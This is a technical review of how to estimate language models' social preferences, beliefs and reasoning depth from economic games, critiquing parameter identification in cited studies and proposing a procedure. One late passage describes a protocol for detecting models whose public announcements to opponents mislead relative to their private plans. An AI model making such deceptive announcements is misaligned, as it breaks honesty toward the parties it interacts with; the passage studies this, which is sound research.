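β and λ can't be estimated separately when every option divides the same total. Each dollar the player gives up narrows the gap by two dollars, so as long as the player isn't behind, the utility difference between two options equals the difference in own payoff times 1 − 2β. The choices therefore identify only the product λ(1 − 2β). For example, choosing (8, 2) over (5, 5) in 40% of draws fits β = 0.56 with λ = 1.17 and β = 0.9 with λ = 0.17 equally well. An ordinary dictator game has this problem no matter how many times the model plays it.

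Changing the price of giving solves the problem. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, each dollar the model gives becomes four dollars for the recipient. If each dollar becomes m dollars, giving one away costs the giver $1 and narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, so giving is worthwhile when β is above 1/(1 + m). That threshold is 0.5 in the ordinary game, where m is 1, and 0.2 when m is 4. Capraro and colleagues describe a human experiment that used five prices, with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.75.

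#### The dictator who gives 30%

Suppose a dictator gives away a share g of a pot of 1, where g is at most one half. The dictator's utility is (1 − g) − β(1 − 2g), which equals 1 − β + g(2β − 1), a straight line in g. If β is below 0.5, the best choice is to give nothing, and if β is above 0.5, the best choice is to give half. At exactly 0.5, all gifts in this range are equally good, so no value of β makes giving 30% the single best choice.

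An average gift of 30% could come from 60% of players giving half and the rest giving nothing, and human gifts do peak at those two amounts. But fitting a model that gives 30% in every draw requires a curved utility function. For example, the utility (1 − g) − b(1 − 2g)², which penalizes the square of the gap between the two players' shares, is highest at a gift of g = 30% when b is 0.625.

### Early estimates from the ultimatum game

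*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) was an early attempt to fit these parameters. It tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with whole-dollar offers from pies of $2 to $10. Six models passed a check of whether they could work out both players' payoffs. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people.

All of these models are now obsolete. More seriously, the guilt estimates treat generosity as a sign of low guilt, because Ross and colleagues calculated the guilt parameter, β, as 1 minus the average share offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 offered 46% and so has a β of 0.54. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62%, more than any other model, and has the lowest β, 0.38. A proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1. The formula would be correct for a different choice, between taking the whole pie, P, and an equal payoff of x for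 each player, because indifference between the two gives β = 1 − x/P.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the same range of pies with Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model. They sampled each setting 100 times at temperature 1 and report an α (envy) of about 0.454 and a β (guilt) of about 0.542. Humans usually show more envy than guilt, but Gemma-7B showed the reverse. They interpret this as a stronger concern about having too much than about getting too little.

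The value of α doesn't fit their description of Gemma's play. They write that its acceptance threshold is close to 1 and that it accepts any positive offer, so the threshold must be $1 rather than a share of 1. Ross and colleagues' version of the formula, α = s/(P − 2s) with s in dollars, then gives a different answer for each pie:

| Pie | $2 | $3 | $4 | $6 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α if the lowest accepted offer is $1 | undefined | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

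The average over pies of $3 to $10 is 0.34, which is closer to 0.454 but still below it. A threshold of $1.43 at the average pie of $6 would give 0.454, and Corazzini and colleagues report thresholds of about $1.5 when the prompt gives the players genders. Either way, most of the estimate comes from the small pies, where $1 is a large share. If Gemma accepts $1 out of $10, its α is at most 0.125.

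Under Ross and colleagues' formula, the β of 0.542 corresponds to an average offer of 45.8%, close to the 46–48% that Gemma offered in the gendered versions. The formula gives any proposer who offers half or less a β of at least 0.5, so guilt will exceed envy unless the responder demands at least a quarter of the pie. The reversed order may be real, but the formula would also produce it for a purely selfish player.

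### Dictator games with nine fitted models

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted a full logit model to choices in a dictator game. They tested ten open-weight models, with about 120 responses per model in the basic game. The prompts varied the size of the pot and asked for the share p to offer, with or without a rationale. The table gives their estimates converted from logarithms and written in this report's symbols (in the paper, α is guilt and λ measures noise). Approximate standard errors are in parentheses, and the table's λ is for payoffs measured as a share of the pot.

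| Model | Guilt β | Envy α | Precision λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 (2.27) | 2.29 (1.09) | 3.96 (1.51) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 (0.03) | 3.30 (0.28) | 2.65 (0.18) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 (0.09) | 1.66 (0.14) | 2.97 (0.17) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 (0.05) | 2.09 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.15) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 (0.14) | 1.75 (0.11) | 3.39 (0.13) |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 (0.15) | 1.10 (0.04) | 2.68 (0.08) |
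| Phi 4 | 1.48 (0.08) | 1.82 (0.15) | 3.20 (0.25) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 (0.11) | 1.72 (0.15) | 3.00 (0.21) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 (0.15) | 1.86 (0.20) | 3.03 (0.27) |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick is more averse to inequality than people are. Eight of the nine guilt estimates are above 1, which, taken literally, means that these models would destroy their own money to reduce their lead over another player.

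The sizes of these estimates mean very little, because every option divides a fixed pot. The predicted probabilities depend on just two slopes, λ(2β − 1) for offers below half and λ(1 + 2α) for offers above half, and two slopes can't determine three parameters. For Phi 4, a β of 0.81, an α of 0.24 and a λ of 10 give the same slopes as the values in the table, so they predict the same choices. The small standard errors probably reflect where the fitting software stopped. The data can still show whether a model's guilt parameter, β, is above or below 0.5. It is below for Maverick and above for the other eight models.

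Even that conclusion assumes that the models understood the game. In the prompt, the recipient can accept or reject the offer, but the dictator keeps the whole pot after a rejection. Phi 4 explained a 40% offer by noting that offers of 40–50% are "commonly accepted", which matters in an ultimatum game but not here. Offers also varied with the role in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% when told that it was Player A, 29% when addressed directly as a player, and 6% when advising Player A. But the advisor prompt also included Player A's goal of getting as many points as possible, so the low offers may just show that the model follows instructions. Several models' offers cluster near both zero and half, a pattern that a single set of Fehr–Schmidt parameters can't produce.

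The human comparison also contains an error. Cook and colleagues give a human guilt benchmark of about 0.42, which is almost exactly the mean envy estimate (0.426) in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), the earlier version of Nunnari and Pozzi's work.

### Acceptance thresholds in 2026

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, collected ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable shares from six models. The pie was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a human, and the other player was a human or an AI. They aimed for 50 answers per combination. They didn't fit a utility function, but we can apply the formula for envy to the average minimum acceptable shares. Standard errors are again in parentheses.

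| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% (0.4) | 0.2% (0.1) | 0.002 (0.001) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% (1.2) | 10.0% (0.5) | 0.12 (0.01) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% (0.6) | 11.8% (0.4) | 0.15 (0.01) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% (0.5) | 16.5% (0.4) | 0.25 (0.01) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% (0.7) | 36.3% (0.9) | 1.3 (0.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% (0.6) | 46.7% (0.5) | 7.1 (1.0) |

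Four of the six models have a lower envy parameter α than the human average of 0.467, and GPT-5 mini's is practically zero. But these averages can hide large differences in how a model behaves across conditions. Llama 3.2 demanded at least half in most conditions, which puts no upper limit on α, yet accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI, so an α of 1.3 describes neither behavior. In games between two AIs, Llama 3.3's fitted threshold rose from about 2% of a $10 pie to 36% of a $1,000 pie, which raises α from 0.03 to 1.3. The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts the same threshold share at every stake, so no single α can describe this model.

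Ultimatum game offers can't give us β, because a proposer may be generous only to avoid rejection. Araujo and Uhlig attribute offers above half to this risk in their revised abstract. We can check for this motive by comparing a model's ultimatum offers with its offers in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten models this way in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, and only five offered more when the other player could reject.

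The extreme offers may not be typical of widely used products. Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all offered between 30% and 47%.

### Payoffs that nobody receives

Because a language model keeps no money, high estimates of guilt are ambiguous. The model may put a lot of weight on the other player's payoff, or very little on its own, which it will never receive. We can estimate only the ratio of the two weights from choices, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish these explanations.

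It helps to specify who receives the model's payoff, because this can change its offers. In Araujo and Uhlig's regressions for a $10 pie and an AI responder, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of the pie when playing for itself and 20% when advising a human. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini also offered 10 to 13 percentage points less when advising a human, while offers by Gemma 3 and Mistral barely changed. Parameters estimated from games in which a model plays for itself may therefore poorly predict how it would handle a user's money.

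The human's money in these prompts is hypothetical too. An experimenter could pay real people according to one randomly chosen decision and say so in the prompt, although the model couldn't check. Without such payments, the estimates depend on the assumption that models would do what they say they would do, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

### Equal splits as a habit

An equal split is the best choice in a dictator game for any β above 0.5. A model would also choose it if it had learned that sharing equally is polite, or if "50" were a common answer to questions about dividing 100. A habit of answering "half" would also produce the small effect of pot size that Cook and colleagues take as evidence of consistent preferences. When they described the same choice as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models gave nothing, which suggests that the equal splits depend on the model treating the choice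 as one about sharing.

The prompt with a multiplier of four can separate these explanations. A model that equalizes payoffs gives $20 of its $100, leaving both players with $80. One that gives half by habit ends up with $50 against $200, and one that maximizes the total payoff gives everything. The whole-dollar games in *Sparks of Rationality* offer another check, because six of the eleven pots are odd amounts that can't be split equally.

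A third test uses the two-menu example. Choosing (9, 1) over (6, 4) gains 3 dollars and widens the gap by 6, just like choosing (8, 2) over (5, 5). The Fehr–Schmidt function therefore predicts the same 40% for both choices. If the model picks (9, 1) much more than 40% of the time, it favors the equal split more than the payoff gap explains, and the utility function needs a separate term for equal splits. Ratings from people could help define that term. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) elicits norms for a model that divides $10 on someone's behalf.

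### When choices have no noise

Language models often give the same answer in every draw. Suppose a model never chooses (8, 2) over (5, 5) and always chooses (8, 6) over (5, 5). Any β between 0.5 and 1.5 then fits, and the fit keeps improving as λ rises, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is infinite. Software will stop at some large number and may report a standard error, but neither is meaningful. More draws won't help if the answers stay the same.

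Using more menus helps to bound β. Between (8, y) and (5, 5), a player is indifferent when β = 3/(8 − y), which is 0.5 for y = 2, 0.6 for y = 3 and 0.75 for y = 4. A model that takes the equal split at y = 2 and the larger payoff at y = 3 has a β between 0.5 and 0.6. The researcher should report that interval and list λ as "too high to estimate". If the model is open-weight and answers with one token, the researcher can estimate both parameters from the logit gaps, even when the sampled answers never vary.

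Cook and colleagues could not fit Gemma 3's parameters because it gave nothing every time in the basic game. Giving nothing is the best choice for any value of the guilt parameter β below 0.5, a range that includes the human average, so this constant answer is not enough to infer, as they do, that Gemma 3's guilt must be very low.

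## Separating preferences from beliefs and decision errors

In a dictator game, nobody responds to the player's choice, so a utility function with a noise term may be enough to explain the choice. In most other games, the choice also depends on what the player expects other players to do and on how far ahead the player plans.

### Four explanations for one cooperative move

Suppose a language model cooperates in the first of two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. As before, mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. At least four explanations fit:

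- The model puts weight on the other player's payoff. If it expects cooperation, any weight w above 0.2 is enough.
- The model is selfish but expects the other player to copy its move. Cooperating and then defecting earns 8 + 10 = 18, while defecting twice earns 10 + 5 = 15.
- The model hasn't planned as far as the last round. A selfish player who skips the usual backward reasoning may cooperate as it would in a long game.
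- The model made a mistake, or simply took the option listed first.

An estimator that leaves out preferences, beliefs or decision errors will attribute the missing factor's effect to another. If a selfish player expects the other player to copy its moves, an analyst who treats round 1 as a one-shot game will conclude that w, the weight the player puts on the other's payoff, is at least 0.2 when it is 0.

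An analyst who ignores the possibility of short planning makes a different error. Suppose the selfish player knows that the other will copy its first move but considers only the current round. It defects, because defecting earns 10 in that round and cooperating earns 8. A player who considered both rounds would cooperate first at any w from 0 to 1. If the analyst assumes full planning, no w in that range explains the defection, so the analyst has to count it as noise, which lowers the estimate of choice precision, λ.

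As in the dictator game, random answers can look like kindness. In the last round, when the other player is about to cooperate, a selfish player with a λ of 2 cooperates 2% of the time. If it also answers at random 30% of the time, it cooperates 16% of the time. An analyst who knows λ but doesn't account for the random answers will estimate w at 0.12.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and decision errors together. Their Preference-Behavior Model starts with a utility function, which we can write as

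U = [m × ((1 − w)X + wY) − q|X − Y| + gE] / 10, with m + |q| + g = 1.

X is the player's total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental score that doesn't count towards anyone's earnings. The material weight m is the total weight on both players' earnings, and w is the share of m that goes to the partner's. The player dislikes a payoff gap if q is positive and likes one if q is negative. The environmental weight is g. The weights have to add up to one because we can't estimate their overall size from choices. Doubling all of them and halving λ would leave every choice probability unchanged.

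When g is 0, this is the Charness–Rabin function from the previous section. The weight on the partner's payoff is w + q/m when the player is ahead and w − q/m when the player is behind.

The other half of the model turns utilities into choice probabilities. For each action, the estimator computes two values. The one-step value is the expected change in utility in the current round. The full value adds the best the player could achieve in later rounds, multiplied by a discount factor d for each round of delay. Each set of values then goes into a logit rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to

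exp(λ × value + b if the action repeats the previous one).

A positive b means a tendency to repeat. The final probability of action a mixes the two rules and adds lapses:

P(a) = (1 − ℓ) × [(1 − s) × P_full(a) + s × P_one-step(a)] + ℓ/11.

Here s is the probability of one-step planning, and ℓ is the probability of a lapse, in which the player picks at random from the 11 available actions.

In a two-round public goods game, planning ahead and caring about the partner can lead to the same contribution. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. For each token contributed in round 1, a selfish player loses 0.4 tokens immediately and gains 0.8 in round 2, so contributing pays if d, the weight on next-round earnings, is above 0.5. A player who considers only the current round, and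 puts weight w on the partner's earnings and 1 − w on their own, contributes if w is above 1/3. A selfish player who plans ahead and an altruistic one who doesn't may both contribute everything in round 1, but only the altruist has a reason to contribute in round 2.

#### Estimation and "behavioral temperature"

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian estimation. They start from prior distributions for all the parameters, weight each combination of values by how probable it makes the observed choices, and draw a large sample from the resulting distribution. The interval for w then reflects uncertainty about how far ahead the player plans. The priors treat the three main weights alike but favor full planning, few lapses and precise choices, so if the data fit a preference and a decision error equally well, the estimate will lean towards the preference.

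They call 1/λ the "behavioral temperature". It is distinct from the sampling temperature T, which they set to 0.6 for every model. At a behavioral temperature of 0.05, the scale of their prior, λ is 20, and a purely selfish player would choose the better of two options one token apart 88% of the time. They estimate the behavioral temperature from play, and the estimate also rises if the utility function or the assumed planning describes the player badly.

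### Three games with announced partners

The researchers used three two-player games of one to five rounds. In every round, each player received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, contributing helps the environment in some scenarios and harms it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
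- In the common-pool resource dilemma, players put effort into extracting from a shared stock. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and too much extraction can make the stock collapse.

The partner was a script that played a fixed number, copied the player's last move, or punished low contributions for one round. The prompt stated the partner's rule, and the estimator assumed the same rule. This is a simple way to deal with beliefs, but the results can't show what a model expects from an unknown partner.

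Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played 500 scenarios of each game. They played 100 of these scenarios ten times each to help estimate the noise. Each model played with no persona and with 24 personas that described priorities in words, such as caring only about the environment or caring equally about one's own money and other people's.

The same models also completed 15 preference tests, ten established and five new. The tests included dictator choices at varying prices and choices between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental organization. No rounds follow these choices, so the estimator needed only λ and the lapse rate.

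### Tests and games give different preferences

Without a persona, all three models put about equal weight on their own money and the recipient's in the tests, but in the games w was close to zero for every model. The environmental weight was also much lower in the games than in the tests. Aversion to payoff gaps was close to zero in both.

Poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the test estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. But low altruism didn't always mean a low payoff for the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, for example, a selfish player may contribute to avoid its own loss, which also protects the partner.

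The tests and games also differ in ways that the utility function ignores. The recipient in a test is passive, while the partner in a game has tokens and makes choices. In the tests, the environmental tokens go to a charity or retire emission permits, but in the games they are just a score, so the gap in environmental weight is the harder one to interpret. However the gaps are interpreted, a researcher who wants to predict play in a game shouldn't rely on dictator-style menus alone.

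### How well the estimates match the personas

Across the personas, the correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in the tests. Despite these high correlations, the instructed and estimated weights agreed poorly at intermediate values, as the averages below show.

| Weight | Instructed | Estimated from games | Estimated from tests |
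|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share, w | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share, w | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality, q | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality, q | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Material, m | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material, m | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material, m | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The estimates from the games barely distinguish an instructed material weight of a third from one of a half. The wording of the personas may be partly responsible. A persona with equal weights on its own money and the environment is described as caring strongly about both, which doesn't imply a weight of exactly 0.5. A model could follow that instruction faithfully and still have an estimated weight of 0.4.

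The persona that cares only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game. The lower estimate could also arise because restraint in that game can both save the resource and raise the player's earnings, so many choices don't separate the two motives. That would keep the estimate close to the prior average of one third.

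### Predicting new scenarios and other games

Abels and colleagues fitted the parameters on three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. The joint fit did better than a benchmark that assumes optimal play under the instructed preferences, but that benchmark is easy to beat because it gives almost no probability to any action except the best one. A fairer benchmark kept the instructed preferences and fitted all the decision errors. The joint fit beat it too, on all six accuracy measures in every game. The models therefore departed from their instructions in systematic ways that carried over to new scenarios.

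The researchers also used each fit to predict choices in the other two games without refitting. In most comparisons, the fit predicted the chosen action at least as often as the optimal benchmark did, and it always assigned the actual choices a higher probability than the benchmark did. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best.

This is good evidence that the estimates capture more than behavior specific to one game, but the transfer test used only the benchmark that is easy to beat. The scores also come only from models with personas, and the same persona prompt appeared in every game, so they don't show that the preferences of a model without a persona carry over from one game to another.

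Abels and colleagues state several other limits. They used one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they don't know how much the estimates depend on phrasing. The games were short, and they didn't test partners who adapt or whose rules are unknown. The utility function leaves out other possible motives. Joint estimation also doesn't guarantee a unique split between preferences and decision errors, because different combinations of the two can predict the same choices.

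### How many steps ahead of the opponent

When the prompt doesn't state the partner's rule, estimating preferences requires a model of what the player expects the partner to do. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. A quantal response model instead applies the logit rule to expected payoffs that account for noise in the other player's choices.

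Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They estimated an average level of reasoning for 22 models, all now several generations old, in 13 types of game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most of the games, but the estimates varied widely from game to game. o1's average level fell from 4.7 in the baseline competitive game to 0.1 in the baseline mixed-motive game, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.1 to 2.7.

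Jia and colleagues' estimator may misclassify social preferences as shallow reasoning, because it assumes that each player cares only about its own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, selfish players at every level above 0 do better by defecting. A language model that cooperates because it values the other player's payoff will therefore be assigned a low reasoning level, however carefully it reasoned. The mixed-motive games include dilemmas of this kind, so o1's estimate of 0.1 could reflect cooperation rather than shallow reasoning.

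Six models have exactly the same estimate, 4.225, in one of the games, probably because each made the same choice in every run. If so, the data can show only that the level is high.

Many games can't reveal depth of reasoning. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 144 games by how many steps of reasoning a player needs to reach an equilibrium. In 36 of them, both players have a dominant action, so selfish players at level 1 and level 5 make the same choice.

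#### Games that give each level its own action

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) requires every level up to some maximum to choose a different action. It shows that a simplified version of a negotiation game from earlier research fails this test, because if a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

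One new version of the 11–20 game allows requests from 50 to 70 and pays a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly two less than the opponent. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and so on down to 50. The unfamiliar numbers keep a model from reusing the published answer. A five-player version pays different bonuses for undercutting one neighbor and exceeding the other, so the best request sometimes rises from one level to the next, and a model can't solve the game by subtracting the same number at every step.

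Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The prompt either described the opponent's level or showed 30 of the opponent's past choices, from which the models had to infer the level. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of correct actions across the models, with past choices taken from the least noisy of the three kinds of history.

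| Game | Level described | Level inferred from past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction (losing bidders also pay) | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game (two players claim shares of a fixed amount) | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet was the least accurate model when the prompt described the opponent's level. It usually calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step too early. In the auction and the demand game, all four models did far worse when they had to infer the level. An analyst who saw only their choices in that condition and assumed they knew the level would greatly underestimate how many steps they can carry out.

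These tests measure ability, since the correct depth of reasoning depends on the opponent. They don't measure how many steps of reasoning a model uses by default against an opponent it knows nothing about.

### Stating what the others will do

Experimenters can also control a model's beliefs by telling it what the other players do. Teo told Qwen 2.5 models how much the other members of a public goods group contributed on average. When that average rose by one token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, and the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more. People who cooperate conditionally contribute 0.5 to 0.7 more.

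In a ten-round game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models keep to a fixed level of reasoning and don't update their beliefs as the game goes on.

Flat or rising contributions don't prove that agents ignore what others contribute. Suppose four copies of a model each contribute 6 tokens plus half of the others' average in the previous round. If they all start at 10, they next contribute 11, then 11.5, and so on towards 12, even though each copy is responding to the others.

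Teo's other evidence comes from the end of the game. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Yet at all but one sampling temperature, it kept contributing in a round the prompt identified as the last. Teo's explanation is that the model has learned to cooperate more in open-ended games but doesn't plan backwards from a known ending. Concern for the other players could also explain the last-round contributions, though not the effect of the open ending. Stronger models may not contribute in the last round, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports last-round defection among them.

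### What models expect a trustee to return

The trust game shows why beliefs need measuring. The amount sent is usually tripled, so an investor breaks even when a third of the tripled amount comes back. A selfish investor who cares only about the average outcome should therefore send everything when expecting the human average of 37% back, and nothing when expecting 30%. If we don't know what a model expects, we can't tell whether it sends money out of altruism or because it expects to profit.

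In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured these expectations in 20 models. They showed a model five past interactions and asked what fraction the next trustee would return. They simulated five new interactions using the answer as the return rate, showed these to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeated the process 30 times. Five interactions give the model little information, so the starting values gradually stop affecting its answers, which settle around what it expects in general.

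GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, which an average would not show.

The method reproduces a model's full range of expectations only if each answer is a random draw from that range. If the model gives its best guess each time, the average will still be right but the spread will be too small. For an ideal Bayesian with the same expectations as the human distribution, the standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.11. The prompt also cast the model as a behavioral economist, so the answers may partly reflect published results about trust games.

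Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1's measured distribution to predict how much the model would return as trustee. The typical error was 0.119, slightly lower than the 0.127 from using the human distribution. A uniform distribution gave 0.161. How much a model returns depends on its preferences as well as its beliefs about what other trustees do, so these measurements are more useful for interpreting its choices as an investor.

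### When actions don't follow beliefs

Even an accurate measure of a model's beliefs won't explain its choices if it doesn't act on those beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. A linear regression trained on a model's internal activity just before it chose estimated that probability more accurately than the model did when asked about the opponent.

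The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had best-responded to the readings. Llama's actual play captured only 34% of the possible gain over random choice, while best-responding would have captured nearly all of it.

The researchers call the readings "internal beliefs", but a reading shows only that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. In these games, a regression on the visible record of moves did nearly as well as the readings, because the opponent's past move frequencies are a good estimate of its strategy. The finding is therefore that the models made poor use of fairly simple information.

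Shifting the models' internal activity towards a different belief moved their choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the choices much more, but didn't reliably raise payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar's models, by contrast, usually chose the best response to the belief they had stated, perhaps because they reasoned before answering, whereas the prompt in the matrix games asked for a single letter.

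Preference estimates can be distorted when a model has good information about its opponent but still chooses the less profitable action. An estimator that assumes a best response has to attribute that choice to noise or to a concern for the other player's payoff.

### A procedure for estimating preferences in games

Together, these studies support the following procedure.

1. **Control or measure beliefs.** The prompt can state the partner's rule, as Abels and colleagues' prompts did. If the study is about unknown partners, the researcher can ask for a prediction in a separate call and use it in the estimator. Some runs should also state that prediction in the prompt, to check whether the choices follow it.

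2. **Simulate players with known parameters.** The researcher generates their choices in the planned scenarios, fits the model and checks whether it recovers the right values. For example, a selfish player's contribution in a public goods game has no later effect if the partner always contributes the same amount, so those scenarios can't reveal how far ahead the player plans. Dvorak recommends the same kind of check for strategy estimates. Abels and colleagues report no such simulation, so we can't tell whether their language models or their estimator compressed the intermediate weights.

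3. **Fit preferences and decision errors jointly.** It's worth refitting with each kind of error left out. If w changes a lot when the estimator omits short planning or lapses, the report should give both estimates.

4. **Predict held-out scenarios.** All repetitions of a scenario belong on the same side of the split, since otherwise the estimator is tested on choices it has practically seen. A useful benchmark is a selfish player with fitted decision errors, which shows how much the social preferences add.

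5. **Predict a different game without refitting.** The researcher should transfer the preferences alone as well as the whole fit, because similar errors in both games could account for part of the success. If the estimates predict new scenarios of the same game but fail in a different one, the researcher should report them as describing play in the first game only.

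## Comparing the strategy a model states with the way it plays

A language model can both play a strategy and describe it, which gives researchers a second way to check their estimate of that strategy. How they should compare the description with the play depends on the kind of statement the model makes.

| Statement | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| A strategy announced before play | Moves in rounds where the announced rule and its rivals prescribe different actions |
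| A reason given with each move | That move, and the facts of the game, such as the opponent's record |
| A strategy written as text or code and then run | The program's moves after every possible history, and the model's own moves after the same histories |
| An answer about what the model would do | Choices made in a separate conversation |

### Agreement with an announced rule

The share of a model's moves that match its announced rule can be a misleading measure of whether it follows that rule, because another rule may match more of them. Suppose a model announces tit-for-tat and then makes 20 decisions. It cooperates after all 14 of the opponent's cooperative moves and defects after only 2 of the 6 defections. Its play agrees with tit-for-tat 80% of the time, but with unconditional cooperation 90% of the time. The two rules prescribe different moves only in the six rounds after a defection,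 where tit-for-tat matches two moves and unconditional cooperation matches four. With an error rate of 0.05, the observed moves are 361 times as likely under unconditional cooperation as under tit-for-tat.

Always cooperate isn't quite right either. Both of the model's defections followed a defection by its opponent, which would happen only 8% of the time if the two had fallen at random among the 20 decisions. Generous tit-for-tat that forgives about two thirds of defections describes the play better, although the 95% interval for that share is 22% to 96% because it is estimated from only six rounds. A study should therefore report how often the stated strategy matches the play in the informative rounds, how many of those rounds there are, and how often the best rival rule matches the play in them.

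Anwar and Georgalos classified the strategies that people and GPT-5.2 stated in their chats with each other, which allows a rough comparison with how GPT-5.2 played. With one chat before the game, GPT-5.2 stated tit-for-tat in 51% of cases and grim trigger in 17%. With a chat every round, the figures were 51% and 2%, and grim trigger also disappears from the strategy shares estimated from GPT-5.2's moves. This mildly supports the estimates, but the figures are averages over games, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 played tit-for-tat in the games where it announced it. The same comparison isn't possible for the people, because 79% of them stated no identifiable strategy in the single chat and 97% stated none in the repeated one.

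An announcement to an opponent is also a move in the game, so a player might announce tit-for-tat to deter defection without intending to retaliate. The protocol in *When Agents Lie* (2026) helps detect this by collecting a private plan, then a public announcement, then a final action from each model. If the action matches the plan but not the announcement, the announcement was misleading. If the plan and announcement match but the action differs, the model changed its plan, perhaps after reading the other players' announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the experimenters assigned the announcements, so a model that broke one might still keep a promise it chose to make.

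### Reasons written before each move

The largest collection of models' stated reasons comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which reports seven repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most included two language models and ten classical strategies. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. The chance that a match ended after any round was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. The models were small ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all are now old. They wrote a short rationale before each of their 31,949 moves.

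Two other language models coded a random 10% of the rationales for whether they referred to the game's length and whether they contained a view about the opponent's type. The coders agreed on 84% of the codes for game length and 87% of those for opponent type. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.75 and 0.60, respectively. Much of the disagreement arose because one coder required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent, while the other accepted any reaction to the opponent's moves.

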